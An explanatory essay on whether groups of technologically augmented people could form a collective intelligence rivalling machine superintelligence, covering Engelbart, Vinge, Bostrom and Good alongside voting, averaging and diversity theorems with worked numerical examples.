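# Collective intelligence from augmented individuals, compared with a single machine superintelligence

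## What does the claim say?

Intelligence amplification means using tools, methods, interfaces or biology to raise what a person can achieve mentally, rather than building a separate machine mind. Writing, spreadsheets, search engines and AI assistants all do this. More speculative versions involve genetic selection or an implant that connects the brain to a computer. Since the 1960s, some writers have hoped that people who had each become more capable would pool and multiply their gains, until the group was far more intelligent than any of its members and perhaps a match for a machine that surpasses humanity. The engineer Douglas Engelbart expected a modest form of this in 1962, and the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought amplification was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI.

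Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, judge or discover, measured by the group's own output because brilliant people can work badly together. The definition doesn't specify how a group is better than its members. It might do more work or handle a wider range of tasks, and neither gain implies the other. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an overview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one although none of them treats anybody better than before. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any single person who works there.

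### Four steps

The claim contains four steps, and each depends on those before it:

1. The enhancement raises what individuals can do.
2. The gain passes from the individuals to the group.
3. The group shares what it has gained and builds on it, so that improvement feeds further improvement.
4. The result rivals a machine superintelligence.

An example shows where the chain can fail. Eleven researchers work together on the same problems, and all of them receive the same AI assistant at the same time.

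Even the individual gain is uncertain. The researchers may spend as much time checking the assistant's drafts as they save by not writing them.

Even if all eleven members become more capable, the team may not. If they all write up experiments twice as fast but one senior colleague has to approve every write-up, the team can release results only as fast as that colleague approves them. Shared errors can even make the team less accurate. Suppose the team settles yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each member, judging independently, is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 75% of the time, because independent errors tend to cancel. If the assistant raises each member's accuracy to 70% and their errors remain independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if all eleven simply adopt the assistant's answer, they make the same errors, and the team is right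 70% of the time, about five points less than before, even though each member's accuracy has risen by ten points.

A team's productivity gain can also be a one-time increase. If an assistant makes the eleven 20% more productive this year and nothing else changes, their productivity will stay at that level next year. The gain compounds only if the team uses the extra output to become still more productive. For example, one researcher might find a better way of using the assistant and teach it to the other ten, who then find further improvements, or the team might build a better assistant. Teaching helps because, as AI Impacts notes, showing someone how to do a task often takes less effort than letting them work it out alone. A 20% gain that recurs every year multiplies output by about six in a decade. But growth will gradually stop if the members keep their methods to themselves or if each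 further improvement is harder to find than the last.

Finally, a group's gains can compound and the group can still fall behind a machine. If a team and a machine start with equal output, and the team's grows by 20% a year while the machine's doubles every year, the machine's output will be about 165 times the team's after ten years. These rates are made up, but the machine would pull ahead at any rates where its output grows faster. The last step of the claim is a comparison, so it depends on facts about the machine as much as on facts about the group.

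### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Most writers on the subject take their vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Such an intellect could run on a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue, but Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. He argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

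By the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he had made room for groups, and he distinguished three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a human brain emulated on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

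Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. His imaginary planet MegaEarth, which has today's means of communication and a million times today's population, would qualify. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. A better conference format or a 50% rise in world population would not be enough to meet the definition.

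A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly and qualitatively smarter, as people are compared with chimpanzees. Vinge had made a similar distinction between speed and quality when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

The three forms suit different work. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order. Collectives do best on work that people can divide into parts, pursue in parallel and check piece by piece, such as designing a spacecraft, and on work that calls for many skills and points of view. Quality matters where the parts of a problem all depend on one another and nobody can verify a solution to one part on its own. Bostrom's example is *In Search of Lost Time*, which one man wrote and which a large team of lesser writers would probably not have equaled.

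Experiments that AI Impacts collected fit this account. In 1924 Gordon found that the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight beat the guesses of individuals, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had individuals, pairs and groups of four play a version of twenty questions. The groups beat the individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. A likely reason for the difference is that people can guess weights at the same time, whereas a good question in twenty questions depends on the previous answer.

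If parallel work is so restricted, a collective may have no advantage over a single fast mind, as *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, argues. Someone running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner. Groups also have the overhead of communication between their parts. So a comparable fast mind should do anything a group can at least as well. The obvious exception is variety, since a group can include people who know different things and approach a problem differently. The post replies that one fast mind could try varied approaches one after another.

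That reply is fair for knowledge, which a fast mind could acquire quickly, but weaker for mistakes. In a 1932 experiment that AI Impacts also describes, Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had rejected them. A mind that cannot see its own error at normal speed may not see it at ten times the speed either. This supports the claim about augmented groups, because a group can offer second opinions, but the eleven researchers lose part of that advantage if they all take their opinions from one assistant.

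Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can solve as it stands, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could eventually solve by first building something better. He finds no definite ranking of the three forms by direct reach, although he suspects that quality superintelligence is in some vague sense the most capable. Their indirect reach is equal, because any of them could in time develop the technology for the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that it can eventually build some kind of superintelligence, but the superintelligent forms would get there sooner.

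Augmented groups and a machine superintelligence have equal indirect reach, so in the long run the groups could solve any problem the machine could. But a group might extend its reach by building that machine, since Bostrom expects enhanced people and better organisations to speed up AI research along with every other kind. An argument for the augmented group as an alternative to a machine superintelligence therefore has to be based on direct reach.

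### The intelligence explosion

The idea of a single machine superintelligence is older than Bostrom's vocabulary. The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which catalogues date to 1965 or 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself, these could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

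Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not warning against it. He also thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The failed date does not weaken the argument, which rests on the definition. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so the first round of improvement follows. The later rounds require a further assumption, that each generation of machines gains enough design ability to handle a harder design problem. Without it, the series could slow down after a few rounds. An augmented group has to meet the same requirement at its third step, where improvements must make further improvements easier. But in Good's picture machines design machines, and software is easy to copy and edit. In the team of eleven, the assistant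 may improve every few months while the researchers who use it stay much the same.

### Three readings

"Augmented individuals form a collective intelligence" can mean three things of very different strength. On the weak reading, augmented groups do better than similar unaugmented groups. On the middle reading, augmented groups gain more than the sum of their members' individual gains. On the strong reading, they become a superintelligence or match one.

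Invented numbers for the eleven researchers can illustrate the difference between the weak and middle readings. Working alone, each researcher solves 10 problems a month unaided and 12 with the assistant, so the individual gains add up to 22. Working together unaided, the team solves 90 problems a month, fewer than the 110 they would solve separately, because meetings and duplicated work take up time. The weak reading predicts that the team with its assistants solves more than 90. The middle reading predicts more than 112, which is the unaided team's 90 plus the individual gains of 22. If the team solved 105, the weak reading would be right and the middle one wrong.

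The middle reading can be written as an inequality. Let G₀ and G₁ be the group's output without and with the enhancement, and let a₀ and a₁ be the output of each member working alone, again without and with it. Then

G₁ − G₀ > Σ (a₁ − a₀),

where the sum runs over all the members. To test it, an experimenter needs four measurements: individuals and teams, each with and without the tool. A study that only compares equipped teams with unequipped ones can support the weak reading at most. Engelbart's conjecture that three augmented people would be more than three times as effective as one is a different comparison again, because a group may already exceed the sum of its members without any tool, and the tool would then get credit that belongs to teamwork.

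Whether a group gains more than its members can also depend on the unit of measurement. A team that rose from 90 problems to 110 would have gained 20, less than the 22 its members gained separately, but in percentages it would have gained 22% against their 20%. Some kinds of output can't be added together. In the voting example, each of the eleven members became ten points more accurate, but a total gain of 110 points has no meaning, so it makes more sense to compare the group's gain with one member's. The group gains 17 points if the errors stay independent and loses five if everyone copies the assistant, while each member gains ten in both cases.

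The readings also depend on different steps in the chain. The weak reading requires only that individuals gain and that their gains pass to the group. The middle reading also requires a surplus beyond those gains, which sharing could produce once, without years of compounding. The strong reading requires all four steps.

The claim also has two versions. One is that augmented individuals could together become a superintelligence, and the other is that they could match a machine superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that Bostrom's threshold for a collective superintelligence is far above any existing human group. But that threshold is fixed by what exists today, while a machine superintelligence may keep improving, so a group could pass the threshold and still fall steadily behind. Bostrom thinks that better networks and organisations might produce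 weak forms of collective superintelligence in the long run, but he expects machines to outclass biological humans, including enhanced ones.

The strong reading is hardly credible when applied to eleven people alone. The team would have to outdo every existing university and company across many fields, so solving any number of problems in one field would not be enough. Defenders of the strong reading are better understood as describing a very large network of such teams, all equipped and closely linked. For the eleven researchers, this would mean that their output keeps rising as improvements found elsewhere reach them, and that their network keeps up with a machine on any problem given to both. Some of those problems cannot be divided into parts, and having more people may not help with them.

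## Who proposed it, and how was it supposed to work?

### Engelbart's augmented person

Engelbart (1962) wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* at the Stanford Research Institute as a report for the US Air Force's research office. He wanted to improve people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He had in mind the work of diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers, on problems that might last twenty minutes or twenty years.

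Engelbart argued that everybody is already augmented by four means. Artifacts are physical tools, including tools for handling symbols, such as a pencil. Language supplies the concepts a person uses to divide up the world. Methodology covers procedures and strategies, and training makes a person good at using the other three. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for human, language, artifacts, methodology and training.

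In Engelbart's view, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. He took the term "intelligence amplification" from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and explained that it implied no increase in anyone's native intelligence. He thought intelligence comes mostly from organisation: nerve cells produce a mind because of how they work together, and tools and methods add further layers of organisation.

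His example of how one improvement leads to others is an imaginary writing machine, roughly a 1962 version of copy and paste. The writer runs a pen-like reader over an old draft, and the machine types the same words into a new one. At first this only saves typing. But a writer who can rearrange text so easily may start to put thoughts down in any order and sort them later, and can then manage a more complicated argument. The writer can also keep files that used to be too much trouble.

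Engelbart tested the reverse of augmentation by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and an untrained hand tired after copying a passage twice. He inferred that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records and developed a different social structure. The experiment shows that a bad tool can hold back the work that depends on it. It's weaker evidence that better tools improve work, because someone who already writes as fast as they can think gains little from a faster pencil.

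### Three people and a factor of ten

Most of this concerns one person at a time. Engelbart describes teams in Part III of the report, which is largely a fictional account of a user called Joe demonstrating his workstation to the reader. He explained that he chose this "fiction-dialogue style" to convey a feeling for what might be possible.

Joe's team members sit at separate workstations and share one structure of notes, arguments and plans. If two people want to change the same material, each edits a copy and they merge the copies later. Someone who disagrees with a point attaches an objection, tagged as something the team must eventually settle. Nobody can dominate, since members seldom have to listen to one another in real time. When specialists from different fields read each other's work, the computer replaces unfamiliar terms with definitions from the reader's own field.

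These features reduce common problems of teamwork, such as waiting for a turn to speak and losing track of objections. This is how individual gains are supposed to reach the group, which is the second step of the claim. Joe says that three people working this way seem "more than three times as effective in solving a complex problem" as one augmented person alone, and "perhaps ten times as effective as three similar men working together without" the system. Neither number is a measurement, because Engelbart invented Joe and his team, although he believed that his fanciful picture was conservative.

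The tenfold figure combines what each person gains with what the team adds. Joe only hints at how much of it is the individual gain. He compares his hourly progress reviews to the daily reviews of someone without the system, because he gets about as much done in an hour as they do in a day. For an eight-hour day, that suggests an eightfold gain.

Suppose an unaided person produces 1 unit of work and an augmented person produces 8. Three augmented people together produce at least 24. If they produce 24, and that is ten times what an unaided trio produces, then the unaided trio produces 2.4. The trio gains 21.6 units from augmentation, while three people working separately would gain 21. Joe's figures barely satisfy the middle reading of the claim, that groups gain more than the sum of their members' gains. Almost all of the tenfold improvement would be individual gains carried over in full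 to the team. The surplus would be larger if "more than three times" meant, for example, four times.

Engelbart's research plan was a sensible test of the first step, but it would not have tested the second. He wanted to augment computer programmers first, partly because they can solve realistic problems without interacting with other people, which makes experiments easier. The researchers would look for obvious gains, such as writing a working program faster or finding the flaws in an existing one.

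### Bootstrapping and collective IQ

Engelbart did plan for the third step, in which improvements lead to further improvements. People who build tools for solving complex problems are themselves solving a complex problem, so they can use each tool to build the next. He recommended that a group of four to six people start with quick, rough tools and use those to build the harder ones. He later recalled that he first used the word "bootstrapping" for feeding a laboratory's output back into its own work.

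Thirty years after the report, Engelbart (1992), in *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, applied the idea to organisations of every kind. He divided their work into three activities:

- **A** is the organisation's ordinary work, such as designing and building aircraft.
- **B** improves A, for example by introducing better design software.
- **C** improves B, for example by finding better ways to choose and test new software.

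Investing in A gives a one-time boost. Investing in B raises the rate at which A improves, and investing in C makes that rate keep increasing.

Invented numbers show the difference between B and C. Suppose an organisation produces 100 units a year. If B adds 10 units every year, output reaches 200 after ten years. If C also makes each year's addition 2 units larger than the last, output reaches 290 in the same time.

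Engelbart called these effects "single and double compounding", but neither is compounding in the ordinary sense. Steady growth of 10% a year would give only 259 units after ten years, yet after thirty it would give about 1,745, while the growing additions would give 1,270. Engelbart came closer to real compounding when he proposed that B and C should also use their own products. If x is the organisation's capability, the loop can be written as

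dx/dt = kx,

which gives exponential growth only as long as k stays constant and doesn't fall as improvements get harder to find.

Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, accepted that the returns on B activities eventually diminish and offered C activities as the remedy. He argued that competing organisations could share the cost of C, as companies did when they jointly developed quality standards. Sharing also spreads the lessons further. But he gave no reason why the returns on C shouldn't diminish too.

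The capability he most wanted to improve was "collective IQ". In *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, his daughter, Christina Engelbart, describes it as a measure of how quickly and effectively a team or organisation can identify and address a complex, urgent problem. Despite the name, she gives no test or scale for it.

Engelbart proposed raising it by handling shared knowledge better. A project team would continually gather information from outside, record its discussions and decisions, and connect both to its plans and designs. In *Boosting Our Collective IQ*, Engelbart (1995) wanted to keep all of this in linked documents, from emails to source code, and give every item an address so that anyone on the team could find it and link to it. This would give a whole organisation the kind of shared workspace that Joe's team had.

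The best evidence for bootstrapping is Engelbart's own laboratory. From the mid-1960s, his staff did their daily work on a system they were building, NLS, which combined the mouse, windows, linked documents and tools for working together. Christina Engelbart thinks the laboratory produced more innovations than probably any other computer lab, and she credits the bootstrapping strategy. The laboratory's record shows that a small team can invent a great deal while using its own tools. But Engelbart picked the team himself, and she doesn't compare it with a similar laboratory that worked differently. She also doesn't show that each round of improvement came faster than the one before. By her account, the innovation stopped when the funding ended, so the process never became self-sustaining.

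Engelbart compared augmented groups with ordinary ones, and with the growing complexity of the problems they faced. He didn't take the fourth step, comparing them with a superhuman machine. In 2003 he still distinguished augmentation from automation, using the example of a bulldozer, which greatly extends a person's ability to dig but needs a trained driver. He also objected to designers putting ease of use first. A tricycle is easier for beginners, he argued, but they can go much further once they have learned to ride a bicycle.

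Engelbart came closest to the strong reading in 1992, when he called digital technology a new type of nervous system around which "higher forms of social organisms" could evolve. He argued that if an animal changes enough in size, its whole design has to change, because a mosquito as big as a person couldn't stand, fly or breathe. Computers, he said, had changed the scale of an organisation's tools more than anything before them. This is a good reason to expect that organisations will need redesigning, but it doesn't show that they will become more intelligent.

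### Starting from a pair or from a crowd

Two years before Engelbart's report, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) recounts that Licklider was frustrated that computers could solve only problems that somebody had already formulated. He wanted a machine that would help formulate problems, and that a person could think with as they would with a colleague. The person would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while the computer did the routine work of preparing for decisions. He hoped the pair would think in ways no human brain ever had.

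Licklider's argument covers only the first step, since he doesn't explain how to combine many such pairs. He also came close to denying the fourth step, because he expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking and regarded the partnership as a long and productive interim.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen questioned whether individual gains have to come first. In *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*, Nielsen (2008) observed that people who work together have to put their thoughts into words or other symbols. Software can process those symbols, but not the thoughts that stay inside someone's head. The more people communicate, the more material the software has to process. Google's search engine, for example, extracts useful information from the links people make between web pages and returns it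 to everyone who searches.

If Nielsen is right, the second step doesn't need the first, because a group can improve even though no member has become more capable alone. Linux and Wikipedia, two of his examples, fit this well, because contributors can build on each other's work without being enhanced. Google fits less well, since one person uses it at a time, and Nielsen admitted that he was stretching the term. He offered no measurements, but said he would sooner give up his calculator than Google.

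### Vinge's easier road

Engelbart and Nielsen wanted better problem-solving, while Vinge, in 1993, presented amplification as a route to superhuman intelligence. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings. Amplification can start with a working mind and add to it, whereas an AI project would have to work out what people really are and then build a machine that is all of that. He also offered a biological precedent, which he called conjectural, that life may have begun as an adjunct to growing crystals.

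Starting with a working mind is an advantage, but mostly for getting slightly above human level. It is little evidence of how far amplification could go after that, when the human part of the system may be the hardest to improve. The argument also assumes that the builders of AI must first understand the mind, but engineers have since built very capable systems without that understanding by training them on large amounts of data.

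Some of the projects Vinge suggested pair one person with one machine. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, and decision software to take guidance from its user as well as give it. Two others concern groups.

In the first, people would use local computer networks to create "human teams that really work", which Vinge defined as teams more effective than their component members. This standard is ambiguous, because a team can outperform its best member and still do less than its members would in total if they worked separately. Vinge suggested treating such a team as a "combination organism" and inventing rules of order for it. Software would help members keep to the subject, give them a shared database and separate their expertise from their egos. He meant this for teams with a task to do, and warned that in politics the same automation would simply enforce the power of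 whoever made the rules.

The second project was to exploit the worldwide internet as a tool combining people and machines. Vinge thought this was progressing fastest and might produce superhuman intelligence first. As evidence he pointed to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the support that Usenet's "group mind" gave system administrators. Usenet did help people solve problems together that they would have struggled with alone. But Vinge also suggested that large networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Volunteers answering technical questions are very far from that, and he described no process that would lead from one to the other.

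Vinge therefore asserted the first two steps and at least sketched how they would work. He asserted the third for superhuman intelligence in general, which he expected to create still greater intelligence in less and less time, but he didn't show that a network of people would do this. He assumed the fourth, since he never compared how far each route could go. He had also hoped amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but he concluded that he couldn't promise it.

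By 2012 Vinge considered networks of people the most obviously promising route, and he proposed a taxonomy of the "group minds" that might result. They could have from two to seven billion members and last for seconds or indefinitely. Their goals could be narrow, as in a crowdsourcing project, or as broad as those of a mass movement. Members might govern the group democratically or follow a charismatic leader, a company might run it as a service, or another group might secretly control it. He also classified group minds by how fast they could respond, how quickly they recruited and how much harm they did. But none of his categories measures how well a group thinks, so the taxonomy can't be used to identify which groups, if any, would be superhuman.

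### The global brain

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen extends the idea to the whole planet. He regards people, their computers and the connections between them as the developing nervous system of a single global organism, and calls this nervous system the global brain. In the 1990s he and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed a way for the World Wide Web to learn, much as a brain strengthens the connections it uses often. When many people follow a link between two pages, software gives that link more weight. If people often go from page A to page B and then to page C, the software can add a direct link from A to C.

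Each reader's choices would help later readers, even if they never communicated, and a better-organised web would attract more use and improve further. This gives a mechanism for the second and third steps. However, the software would track which pages people visit together, not whether the pages are correct, so it could strengthen a popular mistake as easily as a discovery. It would also make knowledge easier to find without doing any reasoning. Heylighen expects higher-level thought to emerge as the network grows more complex, and the strong reading depends on that expectation.

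### Personal superintelligence

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a short letter called "Personal Superintelligence". He proposed that everyone should have their own superintelligence to help them pursue their goals, through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He said that others in the industry planned instead to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. In his view, progress has always come from people pursuing their individual aspirations.

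Zuckerberg's proposal is to assist many people individually. He asserted the first step and relied on history for the second. He included nothing like the shared workspace or rules of order that Engelbart and Vinge thought teams would need. People who each have a powerful assistant may well cooperate more, but they may also use their assistants to compete. Elon Musk's case for brain implants also begins with the individual, since he argues that people need a faster connection to computers to keep up with AI.

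Zuckerberg's proposal also changes the fourth step, because the superintelligence in it is the assistant, which is a machine. If such assistants existed, machine superintelligence would already have arrived, and the remaining question would be who directs it. Many people could share control of it without becoming a collective intelligence.

Other current proposals do set a goal for the group. Tong describes "AI-enhanced collective intelligence" as an emerging framework in which an AI system may be anything from a tool to a member of a human team. The group is meant to outperform both people and AI working in isolation. This goal covers the second step, and also the fourth if the group is compared with the best AI available at the time. It is still a design goal, and Tong describes no mechanism by which the group's gains would compound.

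In his conclusion, Tong argues that people will gain the most lasting benefits when AI becomes an internal part of their thinking, so that a person and a machine act as one agent. If that happened to everyone, there would be billions of such agents, and they would still need a way to share knowledge and settle disagreements.

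## Do more capable members make a more capable group?

### Voting

The oldest theory of how a group can outdo its members is about voting. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, only one of which is correct. He assumed that each member has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is greater than one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. By what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, which rule out ties), and this probability approaches 1 in a very large group. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the correct answer, which will almost certainly come up more often than the wrong one if the coin is tossed enough times.

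A majority of eleven needs at least six correct votes, so the probability that it is right is

P = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 6 to 11 and C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k members from eleven. This is where the figures for the eleven researchers came from, whose majority went from about 75% to about 92% when each member's accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. At 60%, for instance, the chance of exactly six correct votes is 22.1%, of seven 23.6%, of eight 17.7%, and of nine or more 11.9%. The group's gain shrinks at higher levels of accuracy. If the members improve from 80% to 90%, the majority goes from 98.8% to nearly 100%, because voting had already removed most of the errors.

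The argument from jury theorems depends on votes being independent, which is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops people from influencing each other's votes but doesn't make the votes statistically independent. Voters share evidence, training and concepts, and sometimes a hot or noisy room, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

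A shared AI tool is another common cause of this kind, which is why the eleven researchers were right only 70% of the time when they all adopted its answer. Few teams would copy a tool every time, but copying half the time is enough to cancel the gain. The encyclopedia describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability, and the tool can take the leader's place. Suppose that the tool and each member's own judgment are both right 70% of the time. If each member copies the tool a quarter of the time and otherwise judges independently, the majority is right about 86% of the time. If the members copy half the time, the figure drops to about 74%, slightly below the 75% they managed without the tool.

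Recruiting more members doesn't solve this. In a huge crowd that copies the tool half the time, the majority is right exactly when the tool is, so its accuracy falls back to 70%. According to the encyclopedia, shared evidence in general imposes a similar limit. Condorcet's claim that very large groups become infallible is untenable on this view, since a group can't do better than the facts available to it. For example, misleading evidence in a trial will mislead even a thousand jurors.

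The theorem also assumes equal members, whereas an enhancement may reach only some of them. Suppose three people are each right 60% of the time, so their majority is right about 65% of the time. If one of them improves to 90%, the majority improves to 79%, but the group now does worse than its best member, because the other two can outvote that person when they are both wrong. The group would do better to follow the enhanced member every time, which would make it exactly as accurate as that person. But it would need to know whom to follow, and in most real groups nobody has a reliable record of how often each member is right. The encyclopedia gives this uncertainty as one reason to keep a large and inclusive body of voters.

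### Averaging

Many questions ask for a number instead of a yes or no, such as how long a project will take. Groups can answer them by averaging their members' guesses, and a simple equation shows how accurate the average will be. If θ is the true value, gᵢ is the guess of member i and ḡ is the average of n guesses, then

(ḡ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)².

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. The social scientist Page (2007) calls this the diversity prediction theorem in *Making the Difference*. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which applies the identity to teams of AI forecasters, notes that Krogh and Vedelsby had published it in 1994. The proof takes one line of algebra. Each member's error is the difference between their guess and the average, plus the error of the average. Squaring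 that sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross terms cancel across the group because deviations from the average add up to zero.

Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 110 and 120. Their squared errors are 400, 100, 100 and 400, which average 250. But their average guess is 100, so the group's error is zero. Now suppose all four use a tool and guess 94, 94, 95 and 97. Every guess is now within 6 of the true value, and the average squared error has fallen from 250 to 26.5. But the average guess is now 95, so the group's squared error has risen from 0 to 25.

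| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80, 90, 110, 120 | 94, 94, 95, 97 |
| Average individual squared error | 250 | 26.5 |
| Variance of the guesses | 250 | 1.5 |
| Squared error of the group's average | 0 | 25 |

These numbers are an extreme case, since four people rarely average out to the exact truth. A more typical case uses errors that are zero on average over many questions. If the members' typical squared error is s², and the correlation between any two members' errors is r, the expected squared error of the group's average is

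(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With eleven independent members, the group's squared error is one eleventh of a single member's. A correlation of 0.1 between members' errors doubles the group's squared error, and a correlation of 0.5 multiplies it by six. A tool that raised the correlation from zero to 0.5 would therefore have to cut each member's squared error to a sixth to keep the group's error unchanged.

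Something similar happens when people talk to one another. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, rearranged the theorem to show that the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. In the example with the tool, the group's error rises by 25 and variance falls by 248.5, so average individual error falls by 223.5. Whenever guesses become more alike, individuals therefore improve more on average than the group does, and they can improve even when the group gets worse.

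They then reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, in which people estimated a number, communicated and estimated again. Some participants saw each other's numbers, some chatted by text, and others talked face to face. Guesses became more alike in 90% of the trials. People who revised their guess usually improved it, and in most settings they did so even when the group's average got worse. But in a highly centralised network, where a few people had far more influence than the rest, those who revised did no better than chance when the group's average got worse.

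Whether a team should talk before making estimates depends on how it will use them. If eleven researchers each choose their own experiment, they need better individual estimates, and talking helps. If the team acts on a single combined forecast, it may prefer to collect everyone's estimates before anybody talks. Pilgrim and Becker found no sign that communication made the most accurate people's estimates worse, although their measure of expertise was coarse.

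Page drew a stronger conclusion from the same equation, that diversity matters just as much as individual accuracy. The example was seven analysts' predictions of the order in which American football teams would pick the top dozen players in the 2005 draft. The analysts' squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. Their pooled prediction had a squared error of 34.4, lower than any analyst's. The difference between the average and pooled errors, 102.9, is the variance of the analysts' predictions.

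The equation doesn't establish that, because a group can't change the variance of its guesses while holding everything else fixed. Suppose the guesses of the four people with the tool spread out from 94, 94, 95 and 97 to 85, 90, 100 and 105. The variance rises from 1.5 to 62.5. The average guess is still 95, so the group's squared error stays at 25, while the average member's squared error rises by 61. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees only that the group's squared error never exceeds the average member's. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) adds that ability and diversity play unequal parts in it. If every member is exactly right, the group must be too, even with no diversity, but no amount of diversity can guarantee that the group is right.

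Diversity therefore helps when people err in different directions, so that one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. An enhancement can make everyone more accurate and still preserve this variety, for instance if members use tools built on different data and methods.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Voting and averaging combine finished answers, but people who solve a problem together can also build on each other's unfinished answers. Page makes two further claims about this kind of collaboration.

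Methods can be combined, so a team's options grow faster than the number of different methods its members know. If one engineer would speed up an assembly line by splitting a task and another by changing the order of tasks, the team has three options, because it can also do both. Page writes this as 1 + 1 = 3. Three methods give seven options, and in general n methods give 2ⁿ − 1. Eleven researchers who each know a different method have 2,047 options. If they all learn the same new method, they have 4,095, but if each learns a different new one, they have more than four million.

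This counts combinations without measuring their value, so it supports the middle reading of the claim about augmented groups, that a group gains more than the sum of its members' gains, less than it seems to. Most of the four million combinations will be useless or impossible. Variety gives a team more to search, which helps only if the team can tell good combinations from bad ones with reasonable time and effort.

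Page's other claim is that a diverse team can beat a team of the best individuals. He first noticed this in computer simulations and then developed the theory with the economist Lu Hong. In their model, possible solutions lie around a circle, each with a random value, and a problem solver looks for the highest value. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes each solver as having a rule for which positions to check ahead of the current one. For example, a solver with the rule "2, 5, 9" checks the points two, five and nine steps ahead, moves to a better one and starts again from there. A solver who gets stuck hands over to a colleague with a different rule, who may be able to continue. The team stops when nobody can find an improvement.

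In Page's simulations, teams of randomly chosen solvers almost always did better than teams of the best individual performers. The best performers tend to use similar rules, so they get stuck in the same places, while a random team has someone who can get past each of those places.

Hong and Page proved a theorem to this effect under four conditions. The problem must be hard enough that no single solver always finds the best solution. Every solver must be good enough to get stuck in only a limited number of places. For any solution short of the best, some solvers must be able to improve on it. Finally, the teams must be fairly large and drawn from a much larger pool of candidates. Page summarises the result as "diversity trumps ability" and compares its certainty to that of Pythagoras's theorem.

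The mathematician Abigail Thompson rejected the proof in *Does Diversity Trump Ability* (2014). She called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presented them as an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* similarly argues that the mathematics hides a trivial fact.

The theorem's conditions show why the critics think so. If, for any solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it, then a team large enough to include every kind of solver can only get stuck at the best solution. This comes close to assuming that the diverse team succeeds. The other team is at a disadvantage because the proof uses a pool so large that copies of the single best solver fill every seat, and that solver sometimes fails. Copies add nothing to each other, but a company choosing its ten best applicants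 doesn't usually get ten copies of one person.

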